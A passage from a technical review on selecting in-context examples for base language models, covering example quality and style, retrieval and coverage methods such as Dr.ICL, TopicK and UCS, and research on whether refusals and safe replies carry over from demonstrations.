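Flawed requests may also be a sign of poor answers. When Djuhera and colleagues had a model rate the single-turn exchanges in two large collections, unclear requests tended to come with lower-rated answers. Request quality could therefore serve as a quick first filter.

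### Correct examples that don't help

An example can also be correct and still lower accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed only the inputs of examples and made sure each still had the right answer. Accuracy fell substantially in sentiment classification, logical reasoning and maths word problems, particularly for smaller models and harder tasks. It fell further as they changed more of the examples.

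This may be partly because correct examples can leave the rule unclear. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares two pools of ten pairs each. The pairs in one pool fit several possible rules, while those in the other point more strongly to a single rule. Models answered new questions more accurately when they saw two, four or eight pairs from the more informative pool, and the gap generally grew with the number of pairs.

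Something similar could happen with an assistant. If a prompt contains two requests for advice, both answered well with numbered lists, the model might learn to use lists for advice or to use them for every answer. Adding a third example, a factual question with a one-sentence answer, would rule out the second pattern.

### Stronger and weaker collections

For whole collections, "quality" usually means a mixture of these properties. The study that shuffled the answers also compared random examples from two collections, SkillMix and Evol-Instruct, in which models wrote both the requests and the answers. SkillMix has 4,000 examples. A strong model first listed skills that an assistant needs, such as developing training programmes, and GPT-4 Turbo then wrote requests and answers that each combined two randomly chosen skills. Evol-Instruct has 70,000 examples of varying complexity, written by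 the older GPT-3.5.

Three random SkillMix examples did as well as URIAL's three on Mistral-7B and better on Llama 3.1 8B. Three random Evol-Instruct examples did worse than URIAL's on both models. SkillMix also beat Evol-Instruct at every number of examples tested, and when the examples were used for fine-tuning. So randomly chosen examples can match hand-curated ones if the collection is good enough.

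However, the weaker collection also contained excellent examples. When the researchers searched each collection for three examples to add to URIAL's prompt for Mistral, those from Evol-Instruct raised the model's first-turn score to 7.68 and those from SkillMix raised it to 7.43. The average quality of a collection therefore matters most when the selection process doesn't favour good answers, as with an ordinary retriever, which compares requests, not answers.

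It is hard to tell which property made SkillMix better. Its examples came from a stronger model and deliberately combined skills, and they may also differ from Evol-Instruct's in length and layout. To separate these causes, researchers would have to keep the requests the same and change only the answers.

### Measuring and rewriting style

*RIDE*, the study in which Hua and colleagues compared URIAL with retrieval, comes closer to doing this. It measures the effect of a single demonstration with what the team calls value impact. Let $P(q)$ be the base model's answer to request $q$, $P(q, c)$ its answer when demonstration $c$ is in the prompt, and $v$ the judge model's score for one aspect of an answer, such as clarity. Over a set of test requests $Q$, the value impact of $c$ on that aspect is

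$$\overline{\delta}_c^{\,v} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\big[\,v(P(q, c)) - v(P(q))\,\big].$$

If a demonstration raises the clarity score from 2 to 4 on one request and leaves it at 3 on another, its value impact on clarity is 1, the average of the two changes. Hua and colleagues measured value impact on 50 requests from just-eval-instruct and had GPT-4o score the answers on the benchmark's six aspects.

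They then looked at the demonstrations with the highest value impact on each aspect. Numbered instructions for making coffee in a French press did most for clarity (+0.85), but they made answers less engaging (−0.70). A long letter to a landlord about a broken window did most for depth (+0.60) and reduced clarity by 0.67. A list of bands with a friendly opening and closing did most for engagement (+0.48). From these cases, Hua and colleagues identified three helpful styles for ordinary requests: long answers, a human-like tone, and a three-part structure of introduction, steps and summary. (A fourth concerns refusals.)

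These demonstrations differ in subject as well as style, so we can't tell from their scores alone whether style caused the differences. For a better test, Hua and colleagues took 20 high-scoring pairs from the model-written collection UltraChat and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in each style. The table gives the average value impact of the 20 pairs.

| Aspect | Original answers | Three-part | Long | Human-like tone | All three combined |
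|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.26 | 1.19 | 1.60 | 1.24 | 1.69 |
| Factuality | 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| Depth | 0.19 | −0.42 | 0.42 | −0.57 | 0.74 |
| Engagement | −0.56 | −1.63 | −1.47 | 0.75 | 1.32 |
| Clarity | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Safety | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| **Mean** | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 1.02 |

The combined style clearly performed best, and engagement accounts for 37% of its gain over the original answers. On its own, a three-part structure made answers clearer but less engaging, while a human-like tone made them more engaging but shallower.

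Some of these results are odd if only the style changed. A friendlier tone shouldn't make answers more accurate, but the impact on factuality rose from 0.77 to 1.25. Helpfulness also rose by about a point or more with every kind of rewriting. Perhaps GPT-4o improved the content while changing the style, or perhaps, as the judge, it scored more appealing answers higher on factuality. Having GPT-4o rewrite the answers with no instruction about style would have been a useful control.

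Restyling seems to matter more than starting with good examples. Hua and colleagues repeated their whole procedure with randomly chosen pairs instead of high-scoring ones. The best set of three restyled factual examples had a mean value impact of 1.21, compared with 1.32 for the set made from high-scoring pairs. They conclude that ranking the pairs first is necessary, but it added only 0.11, while the combined style added 0.84.

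On the remaining requests in the benchmark, the set made from high-scoring pairs slightly outperformed URIAL. Llama-2-7B averaged 4.17 out of 5 on the five ordinary aspects with this set and 4.10 with URIAL, although its factuality score was lower (3.87 compared with 3.98). Mistral-7B averaged 4.64 with this set and 4.42 with URIAL.

Longer answers could explain part of this. Mistral's answers averaged 305 words with the restyled examples and 215 with URIAL, and the scores were not corrected for length. Hua and colleagues argue that the high ratings come from better content, not length. They cite a test on AlpacaEval requests in which some of their sets scored higher than rival prompts with shorter answers. But their best set produced longer answers than URIAL on all three models in that test. Their stronger evidence is that the restyled examples also improved accuracy on MT-Bench questions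 with objective answers, which extra words alone would not do.

### Human-written or model-written answers

The main argument for human-written answers is that they don't depend on any one model. If GPT-3.5 wrote every answer in a pool, the examples in the prompt will all share its habits and may share its errors. Different people make different mistakes, so three human-written examples are less likely to contain the same one. People can also supply local knowledge that models lack, such as the knowledge of Japanese culture missing from the models Ma and colleagues trained.

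The main argument for model-written answers is consistency, which was part of the reason Han replaced the volunteers' answers with GPT-3.5's. A retriever might put a chatty 400-word answer next to a dry 30-word one, which gives the base model no clear style to imitate. A model can also write thousands of answers to a set length and structure at little cost. If RIDE's results are right, a consistent style brings large gains, at least in scores from judge models.

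There is little direct evidence on whether human-written or model-written examples work better, particularly for open-ended chat. *Are Human-generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-context Learning?* (Li, Wang and Li, 2023) reports one of the closest tests. A model wrote its own examples for each question and then answered with them in the prompt, and the results were compared with those from the same number of human-written examples. With GPT-3.5 and worked reasoning in the examples, the two methods scored within 2.3 points of each other on five benchmarks of maths, science and general knowledge. The model's own examples were ahead on three benchmarks and the human-written ones on two. On a coding benchmark, without worked reasoning, the model's own examples led by 75.6% to 73.8%.

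Results on individual questions differed more than these averages suggest. GPT-3.5 got about 22% of the questions in one set of maths problems right with one kind of example and wrong with the other. Mistakes in the examples the model wrote also seemed to matter. Li and colleagues inspected 20 correct and 20 incorrect final answers to these problems, and found that all five examples were right for 13 of the correct answers but only two of the incorrect ones. Less capable models did better with human-written examples, probably because they wrote poor ones themselves.

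The comparison was not quite even, because the model wrote new examples for each question while the human-written ones stayed the same. This made the model-written examples more relevant. GPT-3.5 had also been fine-tuned as an assistant, and the tasks had answers that a program could check. The results suggest that human authorship is not essential for such tasks, but they provide little evidence about whether a volunteer's advice on a difficult conversation is a better example to copy than GPT-4's.

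Huang and colleagues tested base models on open-ended requests, replacing URIAL's answers with GPT-4's. The two sets of answers worked about equally well on ordinary requests in the larger models, but the results also show a risk of copying a stronger model's style. GPT-4's answers made the prompt only about 100 words longer, but the average answer from the 7-billion-parameter model grew from 212 words to 406. Its clarity score fell from 4.36 to 4.07, and its depth score fell slightly. The 70-billion-parameter model's answers grew by only 13 words, and its depth score rose from 4.33 to 4.46. A small model may learn to write longer answers without having enough content to fill them.

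This wasn't a comparison of human and model writing, however, because URIAL's answers also owe their structure to ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Fine-tuning studies don't settle the question either. Huang and colleagues trained Llama 2 on LIMA's 1,000 human-written examples and on a version of Alpaca with about 56,000 answers from GPT-4. The Alpaca model scored higher on MT-Bench at all three sizes (4.02 to 3.36 for the smallest), but it had about 56 times as many examples. Ma and colleagues found that answer quality mattered a great deal even when people had written all the requests. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.15 after training on requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M with the chatbots' original answers, and 6.82 with new answers from Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers did not try human answers to the same requests.

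A human-written example can help a model match human wording without showing it what to do in a new case. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models with and without the complete transcript of a different flight in the prompt. With the transcript, eight of the nine produced instructions closer in wording to those of real controllers, though the improvement was small (0.016 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap). A judge model's overall score rose by only 0.036, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

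Human-written answers are also hard to evaluate fairly because a judge model may favour answers that sound like a model's. In RIDE, GPT-4o both restyled the examples and judged the results, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that this bias is possible.

The results for SkillMix have the same weakness. On AlpacaEval 2.0, three random SkillMix examples gave Mistral-7B a length-corrected win rate of 12.5%, compared with 8.2% for URIAL, although the two scored about the same on MT-Bench. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the SkillMix answers, and it is also AlpacaEval 2.0's judge and the baseline model that answers are compared against. SkillMix may suit that benchmark better, but a judge bias toward text like its own could produce the same result.

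Han's pool would suit a fairer test, because volunteers and GPT-3.5 answered the same 9,716 requests. Researchers could retrieve the same requests for both versions of the prompt and change only who wrote the answers. They would need to compare answers of similar length as well as the originals, since length might otherwise explain the result. They would also need human raters, or at least a judge model unrelated to the one that wrote the examples.

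## Choosing examples that help and that together cover the request

An ordinary retriever selects examples whose requests are similar to the new one, but similarity doesn't guarantee that an example will improve the answer. Examples that each help on their own may also repeat one another and leave part of the request uncovered.

A retriever that picks the examples closest to a request can miss part of it. Suppose a customer tells a bank's chatbot that the app can't verify their identity and that a shop has charged their card twice. In BANKING77, a collection of short questions from bank customers, Xin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UCS*, found one cluster of seven rewordings of the identity problem and another of four questions about double charges. If bank staff had written an answer to each question, the five examples nearest to the customer's message could all be about identity checks.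 Four of them would then add almost nothing to the first, and the prompt would have no example of how to dispute a payment.

Similarity, usefulness and coverage are therefore worth distinguishing. Similarity is how alike two requests are. Usefulness is how much an example improves a particular model's answer, so the same example can help one model and not another. Coverage is how much of what the request needs appears in at least one of the chosen examples, so it is a property of the whole set.

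### Training a retriever to find useful examples

Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2022), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, used a language model to measure how useful an example is. For requests with known right answers, they counted a candidate example as useful if adding it to the prompt made the model give the right answer a high probability, even if the example barely resembled the request. Testing every candidate this way for each new request would be far too slow, so they trained a small retriever to predict the results.

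In *Dr.ICL*, Luo and colleagues trained a retriever in much the same way:

1. For each question $x$ in the training data, the retriever GTR finds 100 similar questions with their answers.
2. PaLM reads each of these candidates $d$ on its own, followed by $x$, and the program records $p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid d, x)$, the probability of the known answer $y$. (Luo and colleagues used the 62-billion-parameter PaLM for this, because the 540-billion-parameter one was too slow.)
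3. The five candidates with the highest probabilities become positive examples, and those with the lowest become "hard negatives", which look similar to the question but don't help.
4. Further training adjusts GTR so that it scores positive examples above negative ones.

The last step uses a contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,d^+)}}{e^{s(x,d^+)} + \sum_j e^{s(x,d_j^-)}}.$$

Here $s$ is the dot product of two vectors, as in Contriever, $d^+$ is a positive example and the $d_j^-$ are negative ones. The negatives are one hard negative and the positive examples of the other questions in the same training batch. If the positive example scores 2 and two negatives score 1 and 0, the fraction is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Raising the positive example's score to 3 lowers the loss to 0.17, so training moves useful examples up the ranking and the others down.

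Luo and colleagues tested the result on three datasets in which people wrote the questions and supplied the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

| Task | One example, ordinary GTR | One example, trained | Several examples, ordinary GTR | Several examples, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 37.8 | 39.2 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Logical inference | 54.0 | 54.8 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
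| Maths problems | 57.7 | 59.3 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| **Average** | 49.8 | 51.1 | 54.6 | 54.8 |

That gain is small given that training required running a large language model 100 times for every training question, and each task needed its own retriever. The gain almost disappears when the prompt includes several examples, perhaps because an ordinary retriever's top few results already include a useful one. The training also scores candidates one at a time, so it can't teach the retriever which examples work well together.

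Rubin and colleagues report substantial improvements on three tasks. Luo and colleagues' survey lists this work under semantic parsing, translating ordinary sentences into formal commands or database queries. A trained retriever may help more with such tasks, because a query with the right structure can be a better example than one that merely shares the subject.

### Requests with no single right answer

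This kind of training works poorly when a request has many good answers. Suppose the known answer to a question about wine stains recommends salt and cold water. An example that leads the model to recommend white vinegar instead will lower the probability of the salt answer, so the retriever will learn to avoid that example, even if the vinegar advice is just as good. The problem is worse for long answers, because their probability also depends on hundreds of incidental word choices.

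The probability of an answer shrinks with every token, too, which makes long and short answers hard to compare. Hao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PULSE*, avoid this by averaging over the $T$ tokens of the reference answer $z^*$. With a set of examples $E$ in the prompt, the score is

$$\mathcal{G}(x, E) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p\left(z^*_t \mid E, x, z^*_1, \dots, z^*_{t-1}\right).$$

The usefulness of $E$ is this score minus the score with no examples. For each of 64 training questions, Hao and colleagues measured the usefulness of 32 random sets of examples. They then looked for features of the model's internal activations that tended to be stronger or weaker in the more useful sets. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Their retriever gives extra weight to the features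 linked to usefulness when it compares a new request with the pool.

Unlike most work on choosing examples, this study included a writing task, CommonGen, in which the model writes a sentence using given words. On BLEU-4, which measures the overlap of short word sequences with a reference, PULSE scored 10.0 with Gemma 2 2B, compared with 9.1 for the best rival method. Llama 3.1 8B solved 51.4% of maths problems with PULSE and 48.3% with the best rival. But both the method and the tests depend on a reference answer, and writing one sentence is very different from advising someone about a difficult conversation.

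A judge model can replace the reference. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* does this with a greedy search, which adds the most helpful example at each step and never removes earlier choices. The researchers drew 100 examples from the model-written SkillMix collection. They added each one separately to URIAL's three, had the base model answer the MT-Bench questions, and kept the one that led to the highest GPT-4 Turbo ratings for first-turn answers. They repeated this to add a second and a third example. For the paper's final scores, GPT-4 judged MT-Bench, and the AlpacaEval 2.0 figures are length-corrected win rates.

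| Examples in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL's three | 6.95 | 7.28% | 7.00 | 8.22% |
| With one added | 7.61 | 8.61% | 7.52 | 7.53% |
| With two added | 7.77 | 8.16% | 7.47 | 7.78% |
| With three added | 7.81 | 8.19% | 7.43 | 8.55% |

One well-chosen example raised Llama's MT-Bench score by 0.66 points, and the next two together added only 0.20. Most of the 100 candidates helped at least a little when added as the fourth example. AlpacaEval is a fairer test because the search never used its requests. The added example still helped Llama on AlpacaEval but made Mistral slightly worse, so some of the gain on MT-Bench probably comes from fitting the prompt to that benchmark's 80 questions.

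Choosing the first addition alone required generating at least 8,000 answers (100 candidates times 80 questions) and having GPT-4 Turbo judge each one. To save money, the researchers dropped low-scoring candidates from the later rounds. The search produces one fixed prompt for one base model. Repeating it for every new request would mean generating and judging 100 answers each time, and a program that did this could simply show the user the best of those answers.

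A compromise that takes less compute would be to collect judge scores in advance for many request-example pairs, and train a retriever on those scores instead of on probabilities. The retriever would reproduce the judge's biases, though, so it could learn to select examples that lead to long, heavily formatted answers.

### Covering every part of the request

In their survey, Luo and colleagues describe similarity and diversity as the two main aims of choosing examples. Selecting for diversity would stop a retriever from returning five explanations of identity checks, but it doesn't guarantee that the examples cover the request. Examples about tax, football, poetry, chemistry and Rome, for example, are diverse but of little use to the bank customer.

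TopicK, the method in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, ties variety to what the request needs. A program first extracts a list of topics from the pool, and GPT-4o picks the main ones for each demonstration. A small network then learns to predict topics from a text's vector, so it can quickly assess a new request without running a large model. For each topic $t$, the method uses three numbers between 0 and 1: $a_t$ is how much the request needs the topic, $c_t(d)$ is how fully demonstration $d$ covers it, and $k_t$ is how well the model already knows it. The relevance of $d$ is

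$$r(d) = \sum_t \frac{a_t\, c_t(d)}{k_t}.$$

The program adds a weighted measure of ordinary similarity to this and picks the demonstration with the highest total. Once it has chosen a set $S$, it replaces $c_t(d)$ with

$$c_t(S \cup \{d\}) - c_t(S),$$

so that a demonstration gets credit only for what it adds.

In the bank example, suppose the request needs identity checks at 0.9 and double charges at 0.8, and the model's knowledge of them is 0.9 and 0.5. Leaving similarity aside, a demonstration that covers identity checks at 0.9 scores $0.9 \times 0.9 / 0.9 = 0.9$. One that covers double charges at 0.8 scores $0.8 \times 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.28$, so it goes first. A second demonstration about double charges might add only 0.1 to that topic's coverage and so score 0.16. The identity example therefore goes second, and the two examples cover both parts of the request.

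The researchers tested TopicK on six datasets of questions about common sense, science, medicine, law and logical inference, all scored by accuracy. Compared with choosing the nearest neighbours by vector similarity, it raised average accuracy by about 3.0 points for Llama 3.2 1B and 2.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The best rival method on each dataset trailed TopicK by an average of 1.5 points with the smaller model and 0.7 with the larger.

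Such gains are hard to interpret. In one of their cases, the right answer to a science question was "herbivore". A rival method added a second example about carnivores, while TopicK added one about herbivores, which led the model to give the right answer a higher probability. The new example may have supplied missing knowledge, or it may just have primed the model to output the word "herbivore".

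TopicK would need some changes to work for chat. It estimates $k_t$ from the share of the pool's questions on a topic that the model answers correctly without examples, so it needs questions whose answers can be checked. Its topics also seem to describe subjects rather than formats, so if a user wants advice in a table, the chosen examples could cover every subject in the request and still not include a table.

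UCS, the method from Xin and colleagues, works without topics or training. It groups the pool into clusters using the model's own activations, and gives a set of examples $S$ a bonus based on how many clusters it represents:

$$\Phi(S) = K(S) + \hat{U}(S), \qquad \hat{U}(S) = -\sum_{s} (-t)^s\, w_s\, f_s(S).$$

$K(S)$ is the number of different clusters in the set, and $f_s(S)$ is the number that appear exactly $s$ times. $\hat{U}(S)$ estimates how many new clusters would turn up in a further sample $t$ times as large. The weights $w_s$, which are between 0 and 1, keep the estimate stable. $\hat{U}(S)$ is a version of the Good–Turing estimator, which biologists can use to estimate how many species they have missed. If many species appear only once in a sample, there are probably many more to find.

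With $t = 1$ and no weighting, five examples from one cluster have $K = 1$ and $\hat{U} = 1$, for a bonus of 2. Five examples from five clusters have $K = 5$ and $\hat{U} = 5$, for a bonus of 10. The program then looks for the set that maximises

$$U_{\text{base}}(S; x) + \lambda\, \Phi(S),$$

where $U_{\text{base}}$ is the score from an existing selection method and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the bonus.

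The request $x$ appears only in $U_{\text{base}}$, so UCS measures how much of the pool a set covers and relies on the existing method to keep the examples relevant. Xin and colleagues tested three fine-tuned models on BANKING77 and two similar collections, where the task is to sort short requests into categories. Adding UCS raised accuracy by up to 6.2 points (from 60.9% to 67.1%) when the existing method chose the same ten examples for every request, but by at most 2.0 points when it chose examples separately for each request. UCS's focus on coverage probably explains this difference, since variety seems to matter most in a fixed prompt, which has to serve every request.

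Xin and colleagues also tried three reasoning tasks and found gains of up to 12.5 points, but each test had only 40 questions, so 12.5 points is five questions. The clusters are uneven. One contains 8,970 of BANKING77's 10,003 questions, so the method treats about nine tenths of the collection as a single kind of request. The researchers leave longer requests and written answers for future work.

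### Predicting whether examples will work

Some newer methods don't search for the best set of examples and only try to predict whether a given set is good enough. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, first ran a language model on each training question with many random sets of examples and recorded how often it was right. If a share $\rho$ of random sets works for a question, the chance that at least one of $K$ sets will work is

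$$1 - (1 - \rho)^K.$$

Even if only one set of examples in five works, trying ten sets gives an 89% chance of including at least one that does. But it is hard to tell which sets work without knowing the answer.

For this, Wang and colleagues trained small models on the recorded successes and failures. One predicts how hard a new question will be. Others take the question and a random set of examples and estimate whether the large model will answer correctly. The program uses the first set that they predict will lead to a correct answer. If it finds none within a fixed number of tries, it uses a random set and warns that it found no good examples. If a question seems too hard for any set to help, the program skips the search, labels the question as hard, and answers with random examples.

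On five classification datasets, Llama 3 8B averaged 77.6% with this method, 74.8% with examples from BM25 and 73.3% with a random set. The method was also up to 23 times faster than competing methods that train a retriever or ranker.

In *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, Song, Li and Xu (2026) chose examples using Jev, a type of language model that specialises in giving probabilities for decisions such as yes or no. For each of a request's 20 nearest neighbours, they asked Jev whether it would be a useful example, then ranked the neighbours by the probability of a yes. With eight examples in the prompt, a 4-billion-parameter version of Jev raised average accuracy over ordinary nearest neighbours by 3.3 points for Llama 3.2 1B and 6.3 points for Qwen3 1.7B. Jev replaced many of the original neighbours, but on two of the five datasets, the examples it removed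 had been more useful to Llama than those it added.

Song and colleagues also tested only classification. Their approach would be easier to adapt to chat than most, because Jev's assessments don't require a correct answer. However, it is unclear whether Jev can identify which example would improve a letter or a poem.

### When the pool has no good match

None of these methods can find an example that isn't in the pool. An ordinary retriever also gives no warning when a suitable example is missing, because it returns the nearest neighbours however distant they are. Warnings like those of Wang and colleagues would help, although theirs mean only that a limited number of random tries failed. It would be simpler to log every request whose nearest neighbour has a low similarity score. Over time, the developer could use the log to see which demonstrations to commission.

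Missing languages are the most obvious gap. With a pool like OpenAssistant's, a request in Slovak will mostly retrieve examples in other languages, if the encoder can match across languages at all. In *Dr.ICL*, Luo and colleagues mention PARC, a method that does this on purpose, using a multilingual retriever to find examples from areas with plenty of data for areas with little. Their survey lists its tests as sentiment, topic and logical inference, where the output is a label. In chat, the model may also copy the language of the examples as well as their form.

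Leaving a subject out of the examples may matter less, because the model may have already learned the facts, as Mistral-7B had with Facebook's new name. The gap is more serious when the answer depends on something the model never learned, such as how a particular bank handles disputed payments.

A set of examples can also leave out whole forms of conversation. URIAL's three examples each have one request and one answer, so they don't show how to handle a follow-up. The study with the greedy search tested the effect of adding follow-ups. GPT-4o wrote a follow-up question and an answer for each example, and the researchers scored the base models on the second turn of MT-Bench. In the last two rows, a line in the prompt separates the one-turn examples from the two-turn ones.

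| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B, second turn | Llama 3.1 8B, second turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.68 | 5.17 |
| URIAL, one turn each | 5.55 | 5.31 |
| URIAL, two turns each | 5.68 | 6.44 |
| URIAL, one turn each, plus three two-turn SkillMix examples | 6.31 | 6.71 |
| URIAL, one turn each, plus six two-turn SkillMix examples | 5.78 | 6.33 |

For Llama, extending the same three examples by one turn raised the second-turn score by 1.13 points. The first-turn score also rose, from 6.95 to 7.31, so the longer examples didn't make the model worse at simple requests. Mistral gained far less, only returning to the score it had without examples. Doubling the number of two-turn SkillMix examples from three to six lowered both models' scores, which suggests that the prompt needs to show the form of a follow-up only a few times.

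Part of Llama's gain could come from more of GPT-4o's writing in the prompt. To rule this out, the researchers could have added the same follow-up questions and answers as separate one-turn examples. The test would also be easy to repeat with human-written text, because OpenAssistant's conversation trees contain thousands of follow-ups by volunteers. Pools built from only the opening request and its best answer omit these follow-ups.

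### How far examples can generalise

Gaps in the pool would matter less if a model needed examples only to recognise which of its existing abilities to use. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* develops this idea mathematically. Suppose pre-training taught the model a finite set of tasks, and let $\pi(t)$ be the probability of task $t$ before the model sees any examples. An ideal reasoner would treat each example $(x_n, y_n)$ as evidence about the task:

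$$\pi(t \mid \text{examples}) \propto \pi(t) \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(x_n, y_n \mid t).$$

If all the examples come from the task $t^*$, then for large enough $N$ the error in the real model's prediction $M$ satisfies

$$\big|M(y \mid \text{prompt}) - p(y \mid x, t^*)\big| \le \beta e^{-\alpha N} + \varepsilon.$$

The first term shrinks exponentially as examples are added, at a rate $\alpha$ that depends on how well the examples distinguish the right task from the one most easily confused with it. The constant $\beta$ covers effects that don't grow with the number of examples, and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the real model and the ideal reasoner. More examples may not reduce $\varepsilon$.

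If the prompt pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, the task could be to name either the capital or the largest city, so the answer for the United States is unclear. More pairs like these would leave $\alpha$ small, whereas pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul would rule out capitals. This is another reason to avoid near-duplicates, since five examples that fit the same two rules are hardly better than one.

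The researchers compared ambiguous and informative examples. When the task was to name the sport associated with a country, Qwen3-30B answered 56% of new questions correctly with eight informative examples and 16% with eight ambiguous ones. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 60% and 20%, so its size didn't make up for ambiguous examples.

Earlier in the year, the same researchers had studied prompts unlike any in the training data. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, derive the bound

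$$\ell(z) \le O\big(\kappa^{L^2}\big) \sup_{z' \in D_0} \ell(z').$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is the model's error on a new prompt $z$, and $D_0$ is the set of prompts from pre-training, so the last factor is the model's worst error on familiar prompts. $\kappa$ is greater than 1 and grows as new prompts become less like familiar ones. $L$ measures how sharply the error can change between a familiar prompt and the new one. Ambiguous examples make $L$ large, because changing a single example can switch the model from naming capitals to naming largest cities. The bound is a reason to choose examples that define the task clearly, especially for unusual requests. Developers can't use it to calculate how many examples are enough, because nobody can measure $L$ for a real pool, and requests for advice seldom have one correct output to measure error against.

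Even in theory, examples can't lead the model to identify a task it never learned, because $\pi(t)$ is zero for that task and multiplying it by any amount of evidence still gives zero. The ideal reasoner would then choose the nearest task it knows. To get around this, *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* proposes breaking the new task into familiar steps. The total error is then at most the sum of the errors at each step, so one unfamiliar step can spoil the result.

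To test this, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on six-digit addition and then gave it seven-digit sums. A plan that used only operations the model had practised worked fairly consistently. A plan that required seven-digit additions did worse than having the model answer directly.

The same theory applies to pools that combine several collections. A model can still learn the task if every example describes it in the same odd way, but its confusion can grow with the number of examples if they describe it in different odd ways. The researchers gave Qwen3-235B up to 50 addition problems written with the wrong symbol. When the symbol was always ×, the model's probabilities for the right digits stabilized as examples were added. When it varied between ×, / and −, the probabilities still fluctuated even with many examples. A developer who merges OpenAssistant, Dolly and Aya into one pool should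 therefore convert all three to the same template before retrieving examples.

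## Whether safe behaviour carries over from examples

An assistant has to decline some requests, so its examples may need to demonstrate caution as well as format. Han tried one such request, in which the user asks for a brutal "roast" with swearing. The five nearest requests in the pool asked for a dirty joke, the materials and steps for cursing someone, a conversation with a cat that can only meow, ideas for a character with superpowers, and an imitation of a Linux terminal. Volunteers wrote these requests, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the responses, refusing the first two requests and answering the other three normally.

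Han generated four replies from each of two Llama 2 base models, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, and printed one good and one bad reply from each. Both models sometimes declined politely and sometimes insulted the user. The larger model's insults were longer and much nastier, so its greater ability made its failure worse.

Han suspects that the results were mixed because the examples were mixed, and suggests that a larger pool with finer distinctions might fix this. That is plausible, but four replies per model are too few to establish it. At a temperature of 0.7, a prompt will produce both refusals and non-refusals unless it makes refusal very likely or very unlikely. Han also describes only the nearest five examples, though the prompts held about nine on average.

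Researchers could test the conjecture by keeping the requests in the prompt the same, varying how many of them come with refusals, and counting the refusals in a few hundred replies. They would also need to vary the order of the examples, because Han put the most similar ones last, so the effects of similarity and position are hard to separate. Attaching the refusals to unrelated harmful requests would show whether the model copies only refusals of requests like the user's. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) found that the effect of mixed examples varies between models that already have safety training, but they left base models for future work.

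### Answering and refusing

Getting a base model to answer questions doesn't by itself make it refuse harmful ones. When Huang and colleagues added only labels and Markdown to a bare request, Llama 2 7B's helpfulness score rose from 1.61 to 2.68 out of 5, while its safety score fell from 2.12 to 1.47. The two larger models showed the same pattern. Safety may fall because a model that answers properly instead of rambling can also help people with harmful requests.

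Base models seem to have some of what they need to refuse. Arditi, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied a pattern in the internal activations of fine-tuned assistants that controls whether they refuse. They compared these assistants with their base versions on 128 harmful and harmless instructions and found that the pattern was already present in the base versions, even though those don't refuse by default. This suggests that safety training uses an existing distinction instead of creating one.

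In-context examples may draw on a base model's existing ability to recognise unsafe requests. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) put example answers in the prompt without the corresponding requests. The base models still refused unsafe requests, so they must have identified which requests to refuse without being shown.

A large model may behave safely without seeing an example of a refusal. Lin and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B the URIAL system prompt and a single example, about renewable energy. The model's safety score was 4.88, compared with 1.50 for the template alone. The system prompt probably accounts for much of this gain. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the format and system prompt with no examples gave safety scores of 3.19, 3.78 and 4.43 for the three Llama 2 models, from smallest to largest. Smaller models therefore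 seem to depend more on examples.

### Retrieving safe replies that people wrote

Six months before Han's note, Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) used retrieval more narrowly, to make replies in conversation less toxic (*Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*). When a user said something offensive, their program retrieved conversations in which someone had responded well to a similar remark. They mainly tested OPT, a family of base models from Meta.

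The pool was 42,000 conversations from *ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers wrote the good replies, and GPT-3 continued the conversation as the other speaker, which is almost the reverse of Han's pool. The crowdworkers had to base each reply on a social rule of thumb, kindly suggest a better course of action, and show empathy where possible. If the other speaker changed their mind, the crowdworkers wrote something thankful and encouraging.

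Meade and colleagues compared random examples with ones retrieved by BM25 and by a dense retriever. They tested the models on conversations from the same collection as the examples and on DiaSafety, a separate set of remarks meant to provoke unsafe replies. On DiaSafety, a safety classifier judged 57.8% of OPT-6.7B's replies safe without examples. Adding random examples raised this to 68.3%, compared with 71.2% for BM25 and 77.6% for the dense retriever. Random examples of safe replies therefore gave about half of the dense retriever's gain, and choosing relevant ones gave the rest.

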